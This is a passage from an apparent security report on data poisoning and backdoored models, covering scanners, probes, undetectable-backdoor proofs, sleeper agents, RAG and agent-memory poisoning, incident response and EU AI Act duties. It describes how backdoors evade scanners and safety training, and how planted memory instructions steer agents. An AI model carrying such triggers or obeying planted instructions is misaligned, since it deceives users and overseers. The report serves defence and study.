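| Microsoft's scanner | 54 language models, up to 14 billion parameters | Fixed text | 36 of 41 found, 0 of 13 clean models flagged |
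| Microsoft's scanner | 6 language models, about 4 and 8 billion parameters | Insecure code | 5 of 6 found |
| Tanveer's scanner | 22 models | Conditional outputs | 4 of 5 found, all 17 clean models "suspicious" |

Most of the language-model results are for fixed triggers that produce fixed text. Other backdoors give a scanner less to detect. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model normally answers "Lima" when asked for the capital of Peru, even if the user suggests Quito. After the phrase "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its output varies with the question, so BAIT would have no repeated sentence to detect. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input.

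Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner needs the model's files, works best when a trigger produces a fixed output, and is not a "silver bullet". Reese and colleagues go further and call traditional detection obsolete for large language models, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. BAIT's perfect score doesn't contradict them, since the 12 models in that round had ordinary sentences as triggers and outputs.

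### Internal activity and red-team prompting

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes needed no knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

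These signals usually appear only when the trigger is in the input. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found an unusual concentration of attention in backdoored language models, but only on poisoned inputs. A tester without the trigger will see normal activity, so a probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking a downloaded model.

A test that doesn't find a backdoor's exact trigger can still give a useful clue. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" from a 7-billion-parameter model whose real trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, so a tester would know what kind of trigger to look for but still have no proof that the backdoor existed.

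Red-team prompting means trying inputs that might provoke bad behaviour, so it needs no access to the model's parameters. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that a backdoored model can pass standard safety evaluations when its trigger is as ordinary as the current year. Testers can vary the date, language and user's role, but they can't try every phrase. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

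An inexact version of a trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this way, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. This makes testers more likely to find a backdoor by chance, but the researchers note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

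Better tests might close some of these gaps, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that they can't close all of them. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

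The first result covers a tester who can only run the model. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the model changes its answer when the input contains a valid one. Finding an input that exposes the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature. The method works for any classifier, but the guarantee does not hold if the tester can read the parameters.

The second result covers that tester, though for far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a technique that passes data through randomly chosen functions and trains a simple classifier on the result, and to one kind of network with a single hidden layer. The company follows the training procedure correctly on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a tester who has the parameters, the training data and those random numbers can't tell the model from a clean one.

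Both results assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only moderately with problem size. Cryptographers widely accept such assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The second result also doesn't cover the deep networks behind today's language models, so it is still an open question whether someone could hide a backdoor that perfectly in one of them.

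The attacker in both proofs controls the training. Someone who only posts poisoned web pages can't choose the random numbers or insert a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, and cite spectral signatures as evidence. That evidence is weaker now because Qi and colleagues built attacks that got past a detector based on these signatures.

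Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes a theoretical argument that is more encouraging for defenders. If a model can learn from poisoned examples which inputs count as triggers, the defender's model can learn this from the same number of examples. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels alone to plant a rule that only he can learn. But the defender needs examples already marked as triggered or not, which nobody has before finding the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, and it concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

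Where detection is impossible, the bank could add random noise to each application before the model processes it, which may erase a tiny malicious change. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the bank must know roughly how large the change is for this to work. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it, and too much noise makes the model useless.

### Backdoors that survive further training

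Training a model further on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors in image models that survive retraining of the last few layers, and backdoors in language models that survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents" that behaved well until a trigger appeared. Ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts all failed to remove the triggered behaviour, and the adversarial training made it harder to detect.

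Training on clean data weakened some of the backdoors described earlier but not others, so fine-tuning is worth trying but can't replace a test. The buyer should scan the exact version it will deploy, after any fine-tuning or quantization.

Planted behaviour is easier to remove once a tester has found the trigger. One TrojAI method reconstructed triggers and used them to retrain text models, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Neither method guarantees removal, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

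### Acceptance tests in the seven frameworks

The frameworks agree more on the need to test a model than on how to do it.

| Framework | What it asks for before use | Does it address backdoor tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint data security guidance | Integrity checks and supplier assurances | Sets no test for the trained model |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Describes tests and their limits without requiring any | Yes, and it names several methods |
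| NIST's risk frameworks | Evaluate and document security, then decide whether to deploy | Leaves the methods to other documents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Validate the model | Yes, but with no set method |
| OWASP's AI guidance | Red-team third-party models for the intended use | Names no standard scan |
| Google's SAIF | Adversarial testing and red teaming | Names no standard scan |
| ETSI baseline | Developers test before release and operators test before deployment | Requires security testing in general |

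ETSI is the strictest because its testing requirements are "shall" provisions, but a supplier could meet them with tests that would never reveal a backdoor. ATLAS identifies the right problem and leaves the choice of method to the tester. NIST AI 100-2 helps most with that choice, warning, for instance, that trigger reconstruction and model inspection generally assume fixed trigger patterns. None of the seven sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate, or states how much weight to give a clean scan.

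A clean scan is evidence, and its strength depends on what the scanner can find. Suppose a share p of models have backdoors, and a scanner detects a share d of those and never flags a clean model. The chance that a model with a clean scan still has a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If one model in 100 has a backdoor and the scanner finds 88% of them, as Microsoft's did for fixed text, a clean scan lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.12%. If only half of the backdoors are of a kind the scanner can find, it detects 44% overall, and a clean scan lowers the risk only to about 0.56%. An attacker who has tested the model against the same scanner can bring the detection rate close to zero, in which case a clean scan barely lowers the risk.

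A buyer should therefore ask which kinds of backdoor a supplier's scanner has found, how large those models were, and how many clean models it flagged, because a result of "no backdoor found" means little without those details.

### Treating the model as an untrusted component

Because tests can't show that a model is free of planted behaviour, Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted part of the system and designing the application so that an attacker who controlled its output could do little harm. Security engineers already treat data from strangers this way. This doesn't require finding the trigger, so it also helps against backdoors that no test can detect.

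The organisation lists everything that results from the model's output and limits each item. A coding assistant might write code but have no permission to release it, so its code goes through the same review and security checks as a new employee's. An assistant that handles invoices might prepare a payment, while separate software checks the account number against an approved list and a person authorises large sums. These checks must not rely on the same model, or one trigger could defeat both the assistant and the checks.

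The more useful a model is, the more is lost by restricting it. An agent that needs approval for every step saves little time, and reviewers who see hundreds of correct requests may start approving them without looking. Restrictions also offer less protection when the model's output is itself the decision. The bank could cap the size of the loans its model approves automatically and have staff check a random sample, but an attacker could still obtain many small loans. Permission settings cannot stop a backdoored model from giving a doctor a plausible but false summary of a patient's records.

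## Data that arrives after deployment, and responding to a suspected poisoning

A model that passed every test on release can still become poisoned later, because many systems keep taking in data. It arrives by four main routes:

- *Retraining on input.* A spam filter or malware classifier trains again on the messages or files it has recently received.
- *Feedback.* Users rate or correct answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on what they said.
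- *Document stores.* In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt.
- *Agent memory.* An AI agent saves notes, such as a user's preferences, and reads them in later sessions.

Retraining and feedback change the model's parameters. Documents and memories change only what the model reads, so deleting them normally removes their effect. But data that arrives by one route can affect another. If a false document leads to a bad answer, a user approves the answer, and the developer then trains on approved answers, deleting the document no longer removes its effect.

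### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within 24 hours. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a model that learned from its conversations in real time. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS record, attributes Tay's abusive tweets to users of the message board 4chan, who coordinated abusive tweets until Tay produced similar ones. However, Tay also repeated sentences when users asked it to, and press reports at the time traced some of its worst tweets to that feature, which involves no learning. Without Microsoft's training records, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour came from poisoning.

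Vassilev and colleagues report several large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter at about the same time, in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the classifier. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, gave a somewhat different account in 2018. He wrote that spammers reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail, and that Google saw at least four big attempts between late 2017 and early 2018. He had better access to the facts, so the attacks probably came through user feedback. Neither account gives a figure for how much extra spam got through.

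The third case concerns VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many variants of the same program within a short time, and several anti-virus vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files wouldn't run. In this case, the vendors' verdicts at least changed visibly. But nobody has identified the attacker, and vendors sometimes copy one another's labels, which would produce the same result without any model learning from the files.

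In all three cases, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the attackers started after the model's release and counted on its regular updates.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in February 2025 that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Since few people visit the sites, the non-profit suggested that the articles were intended for the crawlers that collect training data.

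NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. About a third of the answers repeated the claim. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that they repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%. The questions probably explain much of the gap, because NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to promote and worded some prompts to invite agreement. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots cited these sites mainly on topics that few reliable sites had covered.

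Neither study shows that the network poisoned any training data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and a link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found it in a live search. A researcher could test whether a false claim came from search by asking the same questions with search switched off. If the chatbot still repeats it, the claim is in the model's parameters, though the model might have learned it from some other site.

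A company can remove a website from its search results in a day, but removing a claim from a model's parameters may require retraining the model.

### Corrupted document stores and agent memory

Poisoning a document store takes far less data than poisoning a training set. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five documents per target question to a store of millions, and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. Vassilev and colleagues cite a later attack, Phantom, that needs only one document. A poisoned document only has to rank highly in the search for the chosen question and then change the model's answer, whereas poisoned training data has to affect the model despite all the other data it is trained on.

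The frameworks disagree about whether RAG poisoning is data poisoning. MITRE ATLAS lists RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) as a separate technique from Poison Training Data, and its entry covers both false information and hidden instructions. OWASP's Top 10 partly includes it under Data and Model Poisoning, which covers tampering with embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to search a store. Another entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08:2025), covers the store itself.

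NIST AI 100-2 uses the phrase "knowledge base poisoning" but classifies the attack under indirect prompt injection. The joint guidance, SAIF and the ETSI baseline all define data poisoning in terms of training data, which excludes document stores. The joint guidance's advice on signatures and access controls still applies to document stores, because that advice covers data used to operate a system as well as data used to train it. NIST's risk frameworks don't classify attacks in this much detail.

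A security team that uses ATLAS will therefore record a corrupted document as poisoning, while one that uses NIST's taxonomy will record it as prompt injection. The NIST label gives a better idea of the repair, which is to delete the document. But it can mislead, because a document that gives a false price contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would let it through.

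ATLAS has a separate technique for attacks on agent memory, AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080). MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes instructions saved to memory from those that stay in one conversation. If a web page told an agent to remember a shop as the user's favourite, the agent might recommend that shop for months. An unsigned summary titled *MITRE ATLAS* states that Microsoft confirmed real attacks on agent memory in February 2026, but this is weak evidence without Microsoft's own account.

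There is little advice on defence. PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS data links no mitigation to RAG Poisoning and only one to context poisoning, although ATLAS itself may have added some since. Organisations can at least restrict who may add documents, and log which documents and memories the model read before each answer, because investigators need that log to tell a corrupted document from a corrupted model.

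### Does a sudden change mean an attack?

Monitoring should reveal problems, but performance can also fall without an attack. According to the NSA and its partners, slow and gradual changes are more likely to be data drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to come from an attacker.

The agencies' own examples of drift don't fit this rule. One is a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which makes every recorded distance 1.6 times larger overnight. Another is a merger that changes how employees use a company's files, which could also happen within days.

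Attacks are also rare compared with accidents. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Suppose that 5% of incidents are attacks, and that 80% of attacks but only 20% of accidents cause an abrupt change. Then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{abrupt}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 17\%$$

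An abrupt change would make an attack more than three times as likely as before, but still less likely than an accident. The 5% share is uncertain because it covers all kinds of attack and excludes any that went unnoticed or unreported.

A more serious weakness is that two kinds of poisoning produce no abrupt change. One is a backdoor, which hardly affects average accuracy. If 20 of a million daily requests contain the trigger, accuracy falls by at most 0.002 percentage points.

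An attacker can also poison a model slowly. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when accuracy falls by more than one point in a week. An attacker who adds enough poison to lower accuracy by half a point a week would lower it by ten points in 20 weeks without triggering the alarm. Comparing each week's accuracy with the accuracy at release would trigger the alarm in the third week, but natural drift would trigger it too.

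The operator can then run two comparisons that the agencies don't describe:

- Test the old model on new data. If accuracy falls, the data must have changed, because the model hasn't.
- Test the retrained model on old, trusted data. If accuracy falls, the retraining did the damage.

Drift usually causes the first result, and availability poisoning usually causes the second. Neither is conclusive, since a model can forget old cases when it trains on genuine new ones, and a backdoor would pass both tests. Poisoned training data can't affect a model until the model trains on it, so a sudden fall in performance between updates points to changed inputs, a corrupted document store or someone tampering with the model file.

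The agencies recommend regular retraining on current data to correct drift. If an operator mistakes the effects of poisoned user data for drift, each round of retraining adds more poison. The agencies also recommend validating the model each time new data or feedback enters it, and an operator should do this before the new version replaces the old one.

### Preserving the evidence

An operator who suspects poisoning should first stop anything that would overwrite the evidence, particularly scheduled retraining. Meanwhile, the operator can switch off the affected function or go back to an earlier version, so that users don't have to wait for the investigation to finish.

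Investigators need the exact model file and its hash, the dataset version, the training code and settings, and any copies of the model saved during training. From the incident itself, they need the input, the output, the documents and memories the model read, and the random settings. According to ExecutiveGov's account of a May 2026 NIST workshop, AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. If a backdoored model misbehaves in 5% of attempts, investigators would have to repeat the input about 60 times for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior again.

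The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 for training and testing AI agents similarly include preserving model weights and the training, evaluation and deployment environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Stored prompts and outputs may contain private information, however, and MeriTalk reports that participants at the NIST workshop raised this conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy. An organisation should decide in advance who may read such logs and how long to keep them.

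In an abstract for the same workshop, published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services tells responders to prepare by listing models, training data and vector stores (searchable stores of embeddings) among the assets they protect.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. One of the simpler ones, TracIn, comes from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) by Pruthi, Liu and colleagues. It uses copies of the model saved during training and gives training example e the score

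$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{k} \eta_k\, \nabla L(\Theta_k; e) \cdot \nabla L(\Theta_k; e^{*})$$

Here e* is the incident (the input together with the bad output), Θ_k is the k-th saved copy, and η_k is the learning rate at that point. Each gradient ∇L is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, training on e also made the bad output more likely, and e gets a high score.

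The method needs a gradient for every example at every saved copy. For each copy, that takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data. Language models typically train on most of their data only once, so using five copies would take about as much computation as training the model five times. Provenance records can greatly reduce this by narrowing the search. If they narrow it to 100,000 documents in the 13-billion-parameter experiment described earlier, the method needs only about 0.3% of the computation used in the original training run.

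Poisoned examples can also make one another harder to detect. When 250 documents together create a backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get an unremarkable score.

Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics as a way to trace an attack back to its source after someone has detected it in use. In *Poison Forensics* (2022), Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues start from one incident and group the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters. They then make the model approximately forget one group at a time. If the bad output remains as strong as before, they rule that group out. They repeat this with smaller groups until only the suspected examples are left.

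They tested the method on six attacks, three of them clean-label, against image and malware classifiers. More than 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. If it did as well on 250 poisoned documents, about eight would remain, far below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But results from small classifiers may not carry over to language models, and the method can't start until somebody has noticed the model misbehaving.

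### Rolling back and retraining

Rolling back means replacing the model with a version from before the poison arrived. It is quick, but it needs a stored copy and a reliable date for the first poisoned example. A backdoor may have been in the model for a year before anyone used it, in which case every recent version has it. Rolling back also removes useful updates made since the poisoning, which matters a lot for a malware classifier that has to recognise this month's attacks.

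The operator must also remove the poisoned data, or the next scheduled retraining will restore the behaviour. ATLAS lists poisoned training data among the ways an intruder can keep a foothold after restarts and changed passwords. A security team that has locked out the attacker may therefore conclude too early that the incident is over.

If no clean version exists, the surest remedy is to remove the poisoned data and retrain from scratch. The cost depends mostly on the size of the model and its training data, because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The estimates below are based on a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

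| Model | Training data | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 14,000 | $28,000 |
| 520 billion parameters | 11 trillion tokens | 24 million | $48 million |

The developer of the smaller model could reasonably retrain on suspicion alone. The developer of the larger one would want strong evidence before retraining, and would also have to repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests.

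### Can a model unlearn poison?

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen examples without full retraining. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, prepare for this before training by splitting the data among separate models that vote, much as in Deep Partition Aggregation. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from a copy saved before that example was used. On a set of shopping records, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on pictures of house numbers it was 2.45 times as fast.

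The result is exact because the new model was never trained on the deleted example. But the method saves less time when the poison is spread out. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random into 20 parts, every part will almost certainly contain some, and the developer will have to retrain all 20 models.

Other methods adjust the parameters of an ordinary model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the examples. These would be much more convenient, but *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reports that several of them did not reliably remove the poison's effects from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. Vassilev and colleagues add that attackers have extracted data that models had supposedly unlearned. So a developer who uses such a method should test the model again with the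 input that revealed the attack and variations on it.

When investigators know the trigger but can't find the poisoned examples, they can prune the parts of the network that respond to it or retrain the model to ignore it, as in the TrojAI experiment described earlier.

### Telling the users of derived models

Other organisations may have fine-tuned the poisoned model, compressed it or trained a new one on its outputs. The developer has to tell them about the poisoning, since repairing the original doesn't fix the models derived from it. A useful notice would give the hashes of the affected versions, the relevant dates, a description of the poisoned behaviour, a way to test for it, and a replacement model.

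Customers need to know the trigger to test their own models, but publishing it would let attackers use it against anyone who hasn't updated. The best compromise seems to be telling known customers first and the public later, as software companies often do with security flaws, though this doesn't help people who downloaded the model anonymously from a public hub.

ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts with vendors to cover incident notification, audit rights and the supply of evidence, because a vendor may hold the technical records needed to investigate an incident.

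### Monitoring and recovery in the seven frameworks

Most of the frameworks ask for some monitoring, but few give much detail on recovery from poisoning.

| Framework | Monitoring | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Joint data security guidance | Monitor inputs and outputs, and validate again when new data or feedback enters | Mentions incident response planning without describing the steps |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Describes monitoring mainly for attacks through prompts | Describes poison forensics, pruning, retraining and fine-tuning |
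| NIST's risk frameworks | Plan monitoring after deployment | Ask for response and recovery outcomes, not specific to poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS | Log inputs and outputs | Remove or repair poisoned data, with no procedure for restoring a model |
| OWASP's AI guidance | Set thresholds for unusual outputs | Version control for data, and a separate incident guide |
| Google's SAIF | Include AI in existing threat detection | Include AI in existing incident response |
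| ETSI baseline | Keep logs, and analyse them for drift and poisoning among other things | Requires incident and recovery plans, and recommends being able to restore a known good state |

ETSI has the strongest provisions on recovery. But an operator can restore a known good state only if they know which state was good, and that is the hardest part with a backdoor. NIST AI 100-2 is the only one of the seven documents that explains how to trace an attack to its training examples, though it gives no success rates.

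Two documents outside the seven give more detail. OWASP's incident guide (2025) has a severity scale and a step for working out how far the damage has spread. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data.

### NIST's plans for incident guidance

US agencies and many companies base their incident response on NIST's Special Publication 800-61. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), covers cybersecurity incidents in general, and NIST plans to adapt it to AI. NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants and sets out the next steps.

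MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. Poisoning belongs in Part A, since the AI system is the target. Related guidance would cover incidents involving training and testing data, and could fill the largest gap in the table. NIST may also extend its advice on logs to provenance, events in a model's lifecycle and forensic evidence. It has set no deadlines for this work.

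The practices of October 2026 arrived sooner but mostly concern a different problem, agents that exceed their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. An action caused by a planted backdoor counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. This exclusion is logical, but responders rarely know at the start whether someone planted the behaviour. They may have to treat the same event as a control incident for the first few days and as a cyberattack once they find the poisoned data.

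## Legal duties, certification and what organisations do in practice

The seven frameworks are usually voluntary for private companies. The European Union's AI Act, however, explicitly requires some companies to address data poisoning. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, although many of its duties start later.

### What Article 15(5) requires

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. The duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

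Those five verbs cover most of the controls described in earlier sections. Vetting sources and signing datasets help prevent poisoning, screening data and scanning models help detect it, and retraining can resolve it. But the article names no method and sets no minimum level of protection. *AI contracts*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, observes that the Act gives little indication of what is "appropriate" and suggests looking to the United States until the EU publishes more guidance. NIST AI 100-2 is the obvious place to look, but it leaves open how much risk to accept, which is what a provider most needs to know.

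"Where appropriate" clearly excuses a system of hand-written rules, because it has no training data to poison. A bank that trains a loan model only on its own repayment records is a harder case. The bank could argue that outsiders can't reach those records. A regulator could reply that employees can, and that applicants supply some of the data when they fill in forms.

The wording also fits insiders poorly, because even a dishonest annotator is arguably not an unauthorised third party if he has permission to label examples. The Act's introductory text also emphasises outsiders. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76* lists training datasets among the assets an attack can exploit, but describes the attackers as "malicious third parties". However, the sentence on training data in Article 15(5) doesn't restrict who the attacker is, so a careful provider would plan for insiders too.

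The Act defines model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for a high-risk use therefore has to consider tampering with the model as well as with its own data. Under a separate paragraph, providers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. That rule addresses bias rather than attacks, but a provider could use the same checks on incoming data for both.

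### Which systems, and from when

The Act has two main lists of high-risk systems. Annex III covers uses such as biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Both sets of duties were due to apply by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It blames the delay partly on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up the bodies that will assess compliance. Some of the systems used as examples in earlier sections would fall under these rules as follows:

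| System | Status under the Act | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's model for approving consumer loans | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Scan classifier that needs outside approval as a medical device | High-risk (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Traffic-sign classifier used as a safety component in a car | High-risk, but under separate vehicle law | Not directly, though future vehicle rules must take it into account |
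| Email spam filter | Not normally high-risk | Does not apply |

The provision on poisoning applies only indirectly to the sign classifier, which is odd because the classifier is the standard example in backdoor research. The Omnibus put machinery in a similar position. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that started using a poisoned loan model in November 2027 might therefore have no duty under Article 15 to look for the backdoor. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data counts as a design change, which matters because retraining can introduce new poisoned data. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

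A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this concession to somewhat larger companies.

### General-purpose models

Large language models come under a different part of the Act because developers build them for many uses. Article 55 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The model in the retraining example, with 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations and would exceed the threshold. The 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned needed about 2 × 10²², roughly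 1/500 of the threshold.

Article 55 requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike Article 15, it mentions neither poisoning nor training data. Recital 115 lists securing datasets as one way to provide this protection, but it mainly covers leaks, theft and unauthorised access. A developer would therefore find it hard to justify leaving its stored corpus open to intruders. It is much less clear whether the duty covers poisoned text that a crawler collects from a public website, because an attacker can put it there without breaking into anything.

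The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that includes checking training data for signs of tampering among its measures against insider threats. Signing the code is voluntary. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus didn't postpone them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and the Commission hasn't yet requested one for general-purpose models.

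A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's language model must meet Article 15 even though it can't inspect the pre-training data. The Act requires most model developers to give such companies documentation that covers the type and origin of the training data and how they curated it. From this, the company should be able to tell whether the developer screened the data, but not how well.

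### The draft European standard

Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. A standard gains this status when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing one for Article 15(5). Their draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), usually known as prEN 18282, came out for comment in May.

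The draft's structure follows the Act closely. The clause on data poisoning has five parts, one for each of the Act's verbs, and defines "control" as limiting or containing the consequences of an attack over time. Other clauses cover "poisoning resistance testing" and "acceptance criteria". According to the draft, it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a solution is adequate. None of the seven frameworks provides such criteria for poisoning.

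These criteria are unlikely to include detailed thresholds for every kind of system. The measures against data poisoning take up about two pages, and the clauses on poisoning tests and acceptance criteria each share a page with several other clauses. The draft lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible when a detector designed for image classifiers doesn't work on a language model. But a provider could also use it to avoid an expensive test, and an assessor would have to judge whether the justification was good enough.

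The definition of data poisoning in prEN 18282, adapted from another draft, ISO/IEC 27090, is broader than the Act's. It includes the poisoning of data used "during inference" or retrieval, so a corrupted document store would count, which it doesn't under the ETSI baseline. However, the scope of prEN 18282 repeats the Act's wording about the training dataset, so it is unclear how far the duty to address poisoning requires providers to protect their document stores.

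The standard is late. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In June 2026 the catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft gave a publication date of 12 January 2027. To save time, the two organisations may skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that the next version would then deal with the comments, so the first version could come out unchanged even if, for example, a national body objected that the poisoning test was too vague.

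The only harmonised standard ready for the Act so far covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October. If the cybersecurity standard came out in January 2027 and took as long to enter into force, it would have legal effect from about mid-April. Providers of Annex III systems would then have seven to eight months to apply it.

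### ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27090 will give guidance on security threats specific to AI systems, including poisoning. The European draft cited it in May 2026 as a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. Because it is guidance, a company can use it to choose controls but not to obtain a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, does allow certification. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation runs its AI work. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls. Five of them concern data:

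- managing the data used to develop AI systems
- acquiring and selecting data
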